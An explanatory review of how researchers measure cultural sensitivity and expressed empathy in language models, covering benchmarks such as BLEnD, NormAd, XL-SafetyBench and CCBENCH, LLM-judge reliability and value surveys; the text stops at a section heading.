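# Measuring cultural sensitivity and empathy in language models across languages and cultures

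## What do cultural sensitivity and empathy mean for a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. People ask them about wedding gifts and quarrels with relatives, and some write to them in grief or panic. A good reply depends partly on the person's customs and partly on what the person feels. Researchers treat cultural sensitivity and empathy as two properties. Cultural sensitivity means fitting a reply to a person's norms and circumstances without giving offence or stereotyping. Expressed empathy is the understanding and concern shown in the words of a reply, whether or not the model feels anything.

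### How developers make a model and researchers test it

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model goes through a vast body of text, much of it from the web, predicting each word or piece of a word from the words before it. After each round of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right words more likely. Customs that people often write about affect those numbers more than customs that people practise at home and seldom describe. During post-training, developers adjust the model again using sample conversations and judgements about which of two replies is better. This teaches the model to answer questions rather than just continue text. It also teaches the model the preferences of whoever made the judgements, including what they find polite or comforting.

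A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. For a question of fact, the rule can be an answer key, but a message of condolence has no answer key, so somebody has to judge it. Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge, which is a second model that is given the prompt, the reply and scoring instructions, and returns a score.

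Whether the marks are any good depends on how well they agree with people's. Researchers often express that agreement as a correlation coefficient, with the symbol *r*. Suppose a person and a judge both score the same set of replies. For each reply, let *a* be the person's mark minus that person's average mark, and *b* the judge's mark minus the judge's average. The sums run over all the replies:

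$$r = \frac{\sum ab}{\sqrt{\sum a^2 \cdot \sum b^2}}$$

The top line grows when the same replies get above-average marks from both the person and the judge. The bottom line scales the result to between −1 and 1. At 1, the two sets of marks have an exact straight-line relation and rise together. At 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 the relation is exact but one set falls as the other rises. If a person gives three replies the marks 1, 3 and 5 and the judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, *r* is exactly 1, although the judge never uses the ends of the scale. A high *r* therefore does not show that the judge is as strict as the person.

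*SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026), a benchmark of 500 emotional-support prompts in English and Ukrainian, used this formula to check a jury of three judge models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) against a native Ukrainian speaker on 300 replies. The jury and the speaker agreed weakly on empathy. On whether a reply suited the user's language and cultural background, *r* was −0.095, which is hard to tell from no relation with 300 replies. Because there was only one human rater, we can't tell whether the jury was wrong or the rater's taste was unusual.

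That doubt is about reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. Using a second rater is one way to check. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), compares two results that show how unreliable such findings can be. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that rude prompts tended to make models perform worse on tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese, but Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that rude prompts made GPT-4o do slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures, and a test can be reliable without being valid. For example, the textbook cites a 2024 review by Sorin and colleagues which warned that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic whatever the replies contain, so even a perfectly repeatable empathy score could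 partly measure length.

### What counts as a culture

Research on culture in language models is hard to validate because researchers have rarely said what they mean by "culture". In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that defined it explicitly. The papers instead used proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for culture. Demographic proxies identify a group of people. Region was the proxy in 37 of 90 papers, language in 35, and both in 17. Semantic proxies identify a subject on which groups differ, such as food, etiquette or values. A typical study combines the two types, for instance with questions about the festivals of one country.

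Language is a convenient proxy for culture because researchers can translate their questions, but the same language can be spoken in several countries. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, Google Research, 2026) gives an example in English: "Are chips usually served hot or cold?" An American would say cold, taking chips to mean crisps, while a Briton would say hot, taking them to mean fries.

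Countries have the opposite problem, since each contains many cultures. A typical Indian breakfast is *paratha* in the north and *idli* or *dosa* in the south, so a question about "the" Indian breakfast has no single answer. One study in the 2024 survey covered only the Jakarta region because the researchers doubted that Indonesia had a general culture to test. Smaller regions don't fully solve the problem. As Adilazuarda and colleagues point out, everyone belongs to several cultures at once, through work, religion, class and politics as well as birthplace, and which of them matters depends on the situation. They also observe that the demographic categories that studies use come from Western debates about diversity. Caste hardly appears among them, though it may matter more than race to a user in India.

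Semantic proxies also have gaps. Questions about food and landmarks are easy to write and mark, but a model can answer them all correctly and still address a grandmother as informally as a schoolmate. Surveys of values cover only the topics in their questions. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, calls such proxies partial windows on a culture and warns that a benchmark may look cross-cultural while testing only a narrow part of culture. Anthropologists raised a similar problem earlier, distinguishing thin description, which records from outside what a group does, from thick description, which adds the group's own account of why they do it. Very little of that account fits into a multiple-choice question.

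Culture is such a broad concept that a data set can hardly represent it without proxies, and Adilazuarda and colleagues call the strategy sensible. It becomes a problem when a researcher tests knowledge of Indonesian dishes and reports a finding about Indonesian culture. Practice has changed little since Adilazuarda and colleagues' survey. In *CULTUREMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 375 papers and found that data sets still rely more on coarse proxies than on social science theories. They add that language, nation and demographic group are not interchangeable, so two studies of "Arab culture" that use different proxies may not be about the same thing.

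A further bias comes from the tests themselves. Many tests of empathy and values began as psychological scales for humans, and psychologists have mostly studied people whom Joseph Henrich and colleagues called WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In their paper "The Weirdest People in the World", as *Culture and Attention* recounts, they objected that leading journals relied on North American undergraduates and that readers took the results as true of everyone. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (January 2026) gives the WEIRD share of participants as 70% to 90% in reviews from the United States, while people from WEIRD countries make up about 12% of the world's population, according to *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*.

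*A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) reports that Chinese and English-speaking participants gave similar ratings to systems that behaved empathically, but Chinese participants gave markedly higher ratings to systems that did not. The Chinese participants may have been more forgiving of these systems. They may also have been more reluctant to choose the lowest ratings, a tendency that earlier research found in Chinese respondents compared with British ones. The paper leaves both explanations open. Until further research separates them, we can't assume that the same rating means the same thing in both groups.

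### Knowledge, values, norms and sensitivity

"Culture" in this research covers at least four things, which the Persian custom of *taarof* helps to separate. Taarof is a system of ritual politeness in which people decline what they intend to accept and offer what they expect others to refuse. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of 450 role-play scenes built around it. In one, an Iranian taxi driver ends the ride by saying "Be my guest this time."

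A model that can explain what taarof is has cultural knowledge. The deference and modesty behind the custom are values, or things people consider important. Researchers usually study values by giving models questionnaires from value surveys, and they call the match between a model's answers and a population's answers cultural alignment. The expectation that the passenger will insist on paying is a norm, a rule for a particular situation. The model shows sensitivity if it insists on paying when it plays the passenger. Sensitivity also requires recognizing where taarof doesn't fit. In another scene, an employee brings a traditional tea from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, whom the model plays. A ritual refusal would be disrespectful here, so the model should accept. A model that applied taarof to everything Iranian would be stereotyping, despite its cultural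 knowledge.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. Chakraborty and colleagues sort the field's aims into nine capabilities, with knowledge, values, language use and safety kept separate. They stress that a capability is not the same as a task. For example, a researcher can test knowledge of Jewish dietary law by asking which foods it forbids, or by asking for a kosher recipe and checking it for pork. Of the papers that propose new evaluation methods, 94% address only one capability, so a high score in one of these papers does not show that a model is culturally competent in general.

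Sensitivity is the hardest of the four to isolate, because a reply may offend simply by getting the facts wrong. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) addresses this with five replies to the same message that convey the same idea in different styles. People from various countries chose the reply that would suit the culture they grew up in. Because the content is constant, their choices depend only on how well the style fits. However, the test covers only style, and a reply can also offend by what it recommends.

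### Understanding a feeling, sharing it, showing it

Psychologists also divide empathy into types. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling and, in the definition that van Duijn and colleagues adopt, knowing that it started with the other person. Sharing a feeling without that awareness is emotional contagion. For example, a mouse with a trapped foot can spread its stress to a companion that may not know what is wrong. Some accounts add motivational empathy, a concern for the other's welfare that includes a readiness to act on it.

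All of these happen inside a person, so applying them to a text requires another distinction. *Proxy patients’ perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses*, a study of counselling, borrows one from the psychologist Barrett-Lennard. Empathic resonance is sensing and understanding another's experience. Expressed empathy is communicating that understanding. Received empathy is the extent to which the other person perceives the message as understanding. A transcript contains only expressed empathy, and there is good evidence that neither resonance nor reception can be inferred from it.

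The evidence on resonance comes from people. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 Americans to comfort a chat partner, played by an LLM, who had a problem such as a lost job or a relative with cancer. The participants first filled in questionnaires about how empathic they were, and LLM judges later scored their messages. The questionnaires accounted for between 0.0% and 0.4% of the variation in the scores. Afterwards 87% of participants said that they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the judges gave ratings that high to only 9%. People may feel less for a program than for a friend. The scores also came from models, though human raters who compared 150 of the conversations ranked them in much the same order. If people's feelings have so little effect on how empathic their writing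 is, warm text from a model is poor evidence that the model has feelings.

Received empathy, or how empathetic a reader finds a message, can change even when the text stays the same. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes research in which people found AI-generated messages of empathy convincing and valuable until they learned where the messages came from. A score for received empathy therefore depends on the message, the reader and what the reader is told about its source.

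*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that on standardised psychological tests, language models of various sizes did well on cognitive empathy but significantly worse than people on affective empathy. The cognitive result is easy to interpret, since a text can name a feeling correctly. The affective result is harder to interpret. A person who reports sharing the sadness of others is describing an experience, but a model that produces the same words may be describing one or only repeating how people talk, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* argues that AI in its current form shares neither joy nor sorrow, so any claim to do so is untruthful, however well the model words it. *Tool or Companion?*, published in September 2026, treats the status of simulated empathy as still in dispute.

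Papers also define affective empathy differently. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) defines it as the capacity to generate a response that suits the other person's state. Raters can score text for this, and a model could do very well without sharing any feeling. *Heartificial Intelligence* requires sharing the feeling, so the same model might have no affective empathy under its definition. Two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about whether models have affective empathy even if they judge every reply the same way. *From Encoding to Generation* also notes that nobody yet knows whether empathetic replies depend on some internal representation of the user's emotion or only on the surface patterns of caring language. Answering that requires studying the inside of models. Raters who see only the reply can score expressed empathy, and their scores shouldn't be used to claim more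 than that.

### From a concept to a score: the Google framework

In March 2026, Dev and colleagues published the most explicit framework for defining and scoring cultural intelligence. It follows a scheme for valid measurement by the political scientists Adcock and Collier, who insisted that researchers define a concept before choosing how to measure it. Dev and colleagues divide cultural intelligence into capabilities, set indicators for each one (behaviours that an observer can check), and only then turn to scores. Their working definition of culture covers what people make, how they behave, and what they know and value.

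The first capability is cultural sensing, which means detecting whether a request depends on culture. A question about a typical breakfast does, while one about the boiling point of water does not. Cultural scoping means working out whose culture the reply should reflect. The request may name a place or just contain a hint, such as a mention of *poriyal*, a Tamil dish. Hints can conflict, as when a user with an American internet address uses the British word "flat" for an apartment. If there is no hint, the model should acknowledge the ambiguity and not default to Western habits.

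Cultural fluency is the ability to write the reply itself, and it has three components. Epistemic fidelity is accurate and sufficiently broad factual knowledge. Representational richness is preserving the variety within a culture, as the answer about Indian breakfasts should. Pragmatic proficiency is adapting content, tone and register so that the reply respects local norms and suits the people it is meant for. This last component is closest to what most authors mean by cultural sensitivity.

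One of the framework's examples illustrates all the steps. A user asks, "What is the best way to disagree with my boss in a meeting?" The answer depends on what psychologists call power distance, the degree to which people accept that power is unequal. For a Dutch office, where power distance is low, the framework's preferred answer is to debate the facts directly. For a Japanese office, where it is high, the preferred answer is to take an indirect approach or wait for a private moment, so that the boss does not lose face. A model that fails at sensing will treat the question as universal and give the advice of an American management book. If it recognizes that culture matters but gives Dutch advice to an employee in Osaka, it has failed at scoping. Since the user hasn't said where they work, the model should ask or explain how the answer would differ.

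The example also exposes a weakness, because "Dutch people are direct" is the kind of thin description that the framework's demand for richness ought to rule out. A junior doctor in Rotterdam may have a boss who takes offence more easily than a programmer's boss in Tokyo. The user's language would not settle which culture's norms apply either, since someone who writes in Japanese may work for a Dutch firm. Asking the user is safer partly because the answer can cover the workplace as well as the country.

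Dev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of indicator for scoring such replies. Knowledge-based indicators have an answer that someone can look up, such as the rituals of a Christian wedding in Kerala. Perception-based indicators concern whether a reply is appropriate and need human raters, or LLM judges that have learned from human ratings. If the raters all come from the dominant culture, a model can score well for fluency by pleasing them and still fail the community it is supposed to serve. Dev and colleagues also warn against rewarding obedience to prevailing norms, because communities argue about their norms and change them. For example, a model that scores well for upholding meeting-room etiquette might give little help to a Japanese employee who wants to challenge it.

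So far this is a plan. The paper reports no scores for any model, and it is not yet known whether raters could apply its categories consistently.

### Why the two properties need separate scores

None of the framework's sample indicators concerns what the user feels. Suppose the question about the boss came from someone in Osaka who had not slept since the boss humiliated him in front of his team. A reply with excellent advice about finding a private moment and using honorific language could do well on every indicator without mentioning the humiliation, which would make it culturally sensitive but cold.

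The opposite failure, a polite reply that breaks custom, is easier to document. If a model answered the taxi driver's "Be my guest this time" with "That's very kind, thank you so much!", it would be gracious but wrong by Persian custom. Gohari Sadr and colleagues measured both politeness and adherence to custom in replies from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of the replies as polite. In the scenes that called for taarof, only 41.7% did what Persian custom expects, compared with 81.8% for native speakers. The model was small even for 2025, and larger or newer ones may do better. Even so, the classifier rated replies as polite that an Iranian would have found presumptuous. Politeness is not the same as empathy, but a rater who looks only for kind words would make the same mistake.

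Some researchers score these properties separately. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) gives separate scores for empathy, cultural sensitivity and help that respects the recipient's norms, but its definitions overlap. It describes empathy as preventing stereotypes, which most authors would count as sensitivity, so a judge who followed its wording might reward the same sentence twice. Chorna also used separate scales for empathetic accuracy and cultural grounding, which revealed that the jury agreed weakly with the human rater on empathy and not at all on culture. A single overall score would have hidden this difference.

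## Can a model recognise local customs and act on them without being told?

In France, chrysanthemums stand for death. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) uses them as an example of a thank-you gift that a model should not recommend there. The simplest test is to ask the model what chrysanthemums mean in France. A harder test is to have it judge a short story in which a guest takes some to a dinner in Lyon. In the hardest test, the user wants something else, such as a card to go with the chrysanthemums, and does not mention customs. This last test is closest to ordinary use, because people who break a foreign custom usually don't know there is one to ask about.

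### Direct questions about customs

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models with direct questions about everyday habits that people seldom write down, such as what children eat as a snack at preschool. Native annotators from 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers dropped questions that made sense for only one country, then put the remaining 500 to five people from each place. Reviewers merged variants of the same answer, such as "go to bed" and "sleep". A model's short answer was correct if it matched any answer the local people had given. The rule needed to be lenient because people from the same place often disagreed, and on average only 3.16 of the five gave the most popular answer.

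On questions asked in the local language, 16 models averaged 79.2% for the United States, 50.8% for Iran, 21.2% for northern Nigeria and 12.2% for Ethiopia. The models' weak Amharic partly explains the Ethiopian figure. But GPT-4 scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, even though both sets of questions were in Korean, so poor command of a language can't be the whole explanation.

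*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 questions about 45 regions, designed to be difficult for language models. A contributor from Singapore, for example, might start from the habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant would turn the habit into a question with four options, which the contributor could then test on a model and revise to make it harder. Five people from the region checked each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer.

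Chiu and colleagues scored the same questions in two ways. In the easy version, the model picks one of four options, so random guessing gets 25%. In the hard version, it sees the options one at a time and judges each true or false. An answer counts only if all four judgements are right, so random guessing gets 6.25%. OpenAI's o1, the best of 29 models on the hard version, scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one. People scored 92.4%.

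Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that judged each option correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right about 61% of the time. But Chiu and colleagues also found a shortcut that inflates the easy score. They used a program that represents words as lists of numbers, with related words close together, and always chose the option closest to the country's name. This scored 40.4% without using the question. A model can therefore gain marks on a multiple-choice test by choosing a stereotype that happens to be right. On the hard version, models averaged 20.9% when a question had several right answers, as when people in China use both chopsticks and spoons, and 49.6% on the other questions. Human scores were only 6.1 points lower on questions with several right answers than on the rest.

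Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the regional pattern remains. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models of the same size on questions about taboos. The models were more accurate on English-speaking countries, Protestant and Catholic Europe and the Confucian countries than on Orthodox Europe or West and South Asia.

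### Judging a described situation

A model may have memorised a custom and still fail to recognise when somebody has broken it. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories from entries in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work that draws on interviews with communities around the world. The stories don't name a country. After each one, the model judges whether the character behaved acceptably, answering "yes", "no" or "neutral".

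In one story, Michael has dinner at his friend Tom's house and clears his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. Without more information, nobody can say whether he behaved well, so Rao and colleagues supply context at three levels of detail.

At the country level, the only cultural context the model gets is that the story takes place in Egypt. It has to recall that a guest there should leave a little food, as a sign of abundance and appreciation, and then notice that Michael did not. A wrong answer could mean that the model lacks this fact or that it failed to apply it to the story.

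The next level gives the model a value as well as the country, in this case appreciation for the host's effort. The value narrows the search but isn't enough to determine the answer, because Michael meant to show appreciation. The answer depends on how a guest in Egypt shows it, which the model still has to work out.

At the last level, the model is told the rule that leaving some food is correct. It can answer by comparing the rule with the story, without knowing anything about Egypt, so a wrong answer points to poor reasoning. The difference between its scores with the rule and with only the country shows how much worse it does when it has to supply the custom itself.

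When told only the country, the three best models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral) chose the right label for 51% to 56% of the stories. Random guessing would get about a third right. Adding the value raised their scores to between 59% and 63%. When given the rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6%, more than 30 points higher than when it had only the country and had to supply the custom itself. GPT-4's scores may be slightly too high because it also helped write and check the stories.

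People scored 95.6% when given the rule and 91.6% when given the value and country. The second figure comes from a very small study in which students from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country. The models were tested on 75 countries, which few people could do, so the comparison favours the human participants.

The models also tended to answer "yes". They did best on stories in which the character follows the custom. On the neutral stories they averaged only 42% even when given the rule, compared with 98% for people. The labels may account for some of this gap. In one neutral story, the rule is that Mexicans may compliment food whether or not they like it, and the character, Alex, shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly. The right label is "neutral" because the rule has nothing to do with sharing. A model that answers "yes" is marked wrong, though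 telling a user that sharing lunch is fine seems reasonable.

Newer models still have trouble recognising local customs. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four frontier models to estimate how people in 90 societies judge 150 everyday scenarios, and compared the estimates with survey ratings from those societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ. For many scenarios, their estimates also gave only a weak indication of which societies were stricter. They were more accurate about some behaviours, especially kissing and flirting, and their errors were somewhat smaller for more developed societies.

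These results are stronger evidence than NormAd's because they don't depend on an etiquette guide's description of a country. They concern averages, though, and a user may disagree with most of their compatriots. Still, a model that predicts everyone will judge behaviour in much the same way will tend to give everyone the same advice.

### Noticing a custom inside another task

NormAd's prompts made clear that the task was to judge manners. Choi and colleagues removed that hint in the cultural half of their benchmark, which covers the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. An AI model with web search first proposed customs and local laws that an outsider might break. Two native speakers per country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, rated the proposals, and the researchers kept 20 for each country. Claude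 4.6 Opus then wrote requests in the local language that hide the problem in a larger task, and the native speakers helped to choose five for each custom or law, giving 1,000 requests in all.

One Turkish custom in the test is that throwing bread away is disrespectful. In a long request about something else, a user mentions, as a small detail, a plan to throw bread away, without realising that anyone would mind. The model passes if its reply shows any sign of recognising the problem, such as a brief warning or a correction. GPT-5.2 judged the replies and agreed with native speakers 87.6% of the time on 350 replies from seven of the countries, which is good enough for comparing models whose scores are far apart.

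The scores of ten large models ranged from 11.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 76.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models detected 69.5% of the American problems but only 38.5% of the Turkish and 37.7% of the Indian ones. They scored lowest on symbolic taboos and gifts (31.5%), a category that includes unlucky numbers and colours, and highest on legal risks (56.3%). Choi and colleagues suggest that laws are written about more explicitly than symbols. Models had also scored lowest on gifts in NormAd two years earlier, where the customs often depended on the number, colour or presentation of the presents.

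Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models that developers had built or adapted for one of the languages. The best of them, South Korea's EXAONE, detected 30% of the problems in its own country, and most of the others detected fewer than 15%. This shows that a model can specialise in a language without becoming sensitive to its speakers' customs. It does not show that local training is useless, because many of these models are small and the larger ones generally did better.

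### Does knowing a custom predict acting on it?

In March 2026, *AdaCultureSafe* described the relation between cultural knowledge and culturally safe replies as little explored. Several experiments have addressed it since. Choi and colleagues gave the ten large models a short version of each request, in which the user mentions the plan and little else. The table compares how often the models recognised the same 200 customs in the short and long requests.

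| Model | Short request | Inside a larger task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 76.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 87.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 87.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.9% | 25.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 69.8% | 13.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.8% | 11.5% |

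The average fell from 83.2% on the short requests to 49.9% on the long ones, and every model's score dropped. Scores in the two columns have a correlation of about 0.87, or 0.71 without Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, so models that recognise more customs in short requests tend to catch more of them in long ones. But a model's score on short requests is a poor guide to how far it will fall. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 were one point apart on the short requests and 39 points apart on the long ones.

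Choi and colleagues warn that the two conditions also differ in length and framing, so distraction may not explain the whole drop. Even the short requests did not test knowledge alone, because the user never asked about the custom. A model that gives no warning may have recognised the problem but judged it too minor to raise during another task, though the result is the same for the user who takes the chrysanthemums to dinner.

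*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* sorts taboos by whether a model recognises them and whether it acts on them. In every reported result, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B recognised but did not act on more than 48% of taboos. Both models are small, and GPT-4o-mini is also old.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models fail at inferring where a user comes from or at acting on it. They used units of measurement because each country has a fixed standard, whereas people disagree about correct etiquette. A user chats with the model, shows it a picture and asks, for example, what the temperature is. A French user should get 40 °C and an American 104 °F. The user never names a country but may mention buying a thermometer at Fnac, a French retailer, or give a phone number in the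 French format. The researchers separately asked the model where the user came from.

Miao and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models named the right country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but their choice of unit improved much more slowly. The researchers then instructed the models to work out the user's background before answering. For the best model in each family that they tested this way, the choice of unit became at least as accurate as the guess about the country. The models evidently already had both facts, the user's country and the unit used there, but had not combined them. In smaller models, the choice of unit remained less accurate than the guess about the country, even with the instruction.

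Units are an easy case, because each country has a standard answer and nobody takes offence at a wrong one. The experiment shows that a model can fail to use what it has learned, but not that the same instruction would work for condolences or wedding gifts. It also doesn't show what happens inside the model. *The Culture Within* (2026) examines this, noting that a model may encode a norm without relying on it. It gives a model a norm that contradicts what the model has learned about a country, then tests whether that knowledge persists.

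### Assuming too much

A model that always acted on what it knew about a country's customs would misjudge the many people from there who don't follow them. In 2024, Myung and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong answers and classed 48% of those about Ethiopia as stereotypes. For West Java, the model often answered questions about food with *seblak*, a famous dish from the region, regardless of what was asked.

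A user's name can be enough to trigger such assumptions. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pawar and colleagues in which models that learned a user's name relied on assumptions about the majority culture. Some models guess without any clues. When Miao and colleagues asked where a user came from after an empty conversation, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen named the United States 94% of the time, while a smaller Qwen declined to guess.

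Miao and colleagues warn that too much personalisation can reinforce stereotypes and serve bicultural people badly. Rao and colleagues add that users may find a model's mimicry manipulative, particularly if it looks like a shortcut to acceptance by their group. They would let users state their own norms or opt out of some kinds of adaptation.

XL-SafetyBench can't detect a model that attaches cultural warnings to everything, because every one of its requests contains a problem. A test that penalises both missing a custom and applying one needlessly must also include cases in which the custom should not affect the reply. The benchmark on Persian *taarof* has some, such as the scene in which a chief executive ought to accept the tea. Miao and colleagues get a similar effect by giving the same conversation to users from different countries, so a model that always uses the same temperature unit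 fails for either the American or the French users. But this method still treats everyone from a country alike.

Varadarajan and colleagues built their benchmark, released in July 2026, around differences between people of the same culture. They took health norms from profiles of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese) and linked each norm to the values behind it. For example, they linked an Afghan patient's hesitation to ask questions to respect for authority and politeness. They then created ten imaginary patients per culture, 60 in all, randomly set each patient's values to +1 (the patient holds it) or −1 (the patient does not), and averaged the values behind each norm. In the Afghan example, a patient who holds both values follows the norm, one who holds neither avoids it, and one who holds only one is neutral.

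For each patient, GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 earlier conversations with a chatbot. The researchers removed direct statements such as "I am from Nepal", but kept hints such as a greeting of "Namaste" or a remark about halal food. The tested model reads these conversations and answers 52 questions that real people asked on health forums. GPT-5.2 also wrote a checklist for each patient, with one item for every norm the patient follows or avoids, and marked the replies against it.

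This gives two rates. Let *F* be the share of items that a model satisfies for norms the patient follows, and *A* the share for norms the patient avoids. The final score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2FA}{F + A}$$

A model that ignored every custom might have *F* = 0 and *A* = 1, and one that imposed every custom on every patient would have the reverse. An ordinary average would give both models 0.5, but the harmonic mean gives them 0, so a model has to tell the two kinds of patient apart to score well.

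Varadarajan and colleagues tested five models. The table gives the two rates for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the models received more help.

| What the model receives | GPT-5.2, *F* | GPT-5.2, *A* | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *F* | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| The earlier conversations as well | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| An instruction to look for cultural clues in them | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
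| A list of the patient's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

With the earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 scored highest of the five models, at only 0.115. The first row shows that it satisfied 47.3% of the items for patients who avoid their culture's norms before it knew anything about the patient, because ordinary medical advice in English rarely mentions Afghan or Nepali customs. This is why it seems much better at serving those patients. Reading 18 conversations added only about four points to *A* and three to *F*. Varadarajan and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent resistance to stereotypes mainly to a Western default.

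The last row is harder to interpret. Even with a list of the patient's norms, GPT-5.2 satisfied only 22.2% of the items for norms that the patient follows. Because the model had the list, the low score can't be explained by not knowing the norms or missing a hint. Either the models use the information poorly or the checklist is too demanding for a single reply.

The checklist may score some replies wrongly. One norm is that the patient may stop taking a prescribed medicine as soon as the symptoms ease. A good doctor would explain why the patient should finish the course, but whether a model gets credit for doing so depends on how GPT-5.2 worded the item. A reply about a rash that also covered fasting, herbal remedies and the views of the family elders would satisfy more items, but the patient might find it stereotyped.

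The marking is also less reliable than in XL-SafetyBench. On a sample of 50 replies, two human annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time, and GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models under test, agreed with them 64% and 62% of the time. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how often real patients would get unsuitable advice. The rise in *F* from one row to the next is more trustworthy, since the patients and the standard stay the same. Stating the norms outright helped much more than the conversations did, which suggests that the models miss many of the hints in a conversation.

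None of these benchmarks gives separate credit for admitting that the user's culture is unclear, which Dev and colleagues recommend. The test of measurement units allows only one value and one unit in each answer. A careful reply to a stranger would give the temperature in both scales, as 40 °C (104 °F).

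## Whose values do a model's survey answers resemble?

People in every country disagree about whether abortion is ever justifiable, so local people can't confirm a right answer as they can for whether a guest in Egypt should leave some food on the plate. To study a model's values, researchers ask it survey questions and compare its answers with those of thousands of people. Most studies have found that models answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. This pattern appeared in OpenAI's models from 2020 to 2024 and, in most later tests, in newer models and models built in China.

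### The surveys of people

Most of these studies use the World Values Survey. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981 as an extension of the European Values Study, according to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025), and it has since covered more than 120 societies. Interviewers repeat it in waves, and the seventh, from 2017 to 2022, has 290 questions on subjects such as religion, migration and divorce.

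Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's questions to draw a map of the world's societies. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of minorities and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which give those three less weight.

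*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists which answers move people's scores in which direction. People score closer to the survival end if they say that they are unhappy, that one can't be too careful with others, that homosexuality is never justifiable, that they would not sign a petition, or that security matters more than self-expression. They score closer to the traditional end if they say God is very important, reject abortion, or want children to learn obedience and faith rather than independence. The remaining two questions, on national pride and respect for authority, also belong to the vertical axis.

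The other common instrument is the Values Survey Module, developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. It has 24 questions and gives a country six scores. One is for power distance, which matters for the question about disagreeing with a boss. The others are for individualism, masculinity (roughly, valuing competition over care), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

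Hofstede's scores are hard to apply to models. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) explains that each formula includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and that nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores. A model could therefore seem close to Sweden or far from it depending on an arbitrary choice of constant. The survey's manual also warns against comparing groups that differ in anything except nationality, such as students in one country and managers in another.

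### Placing a model on the map

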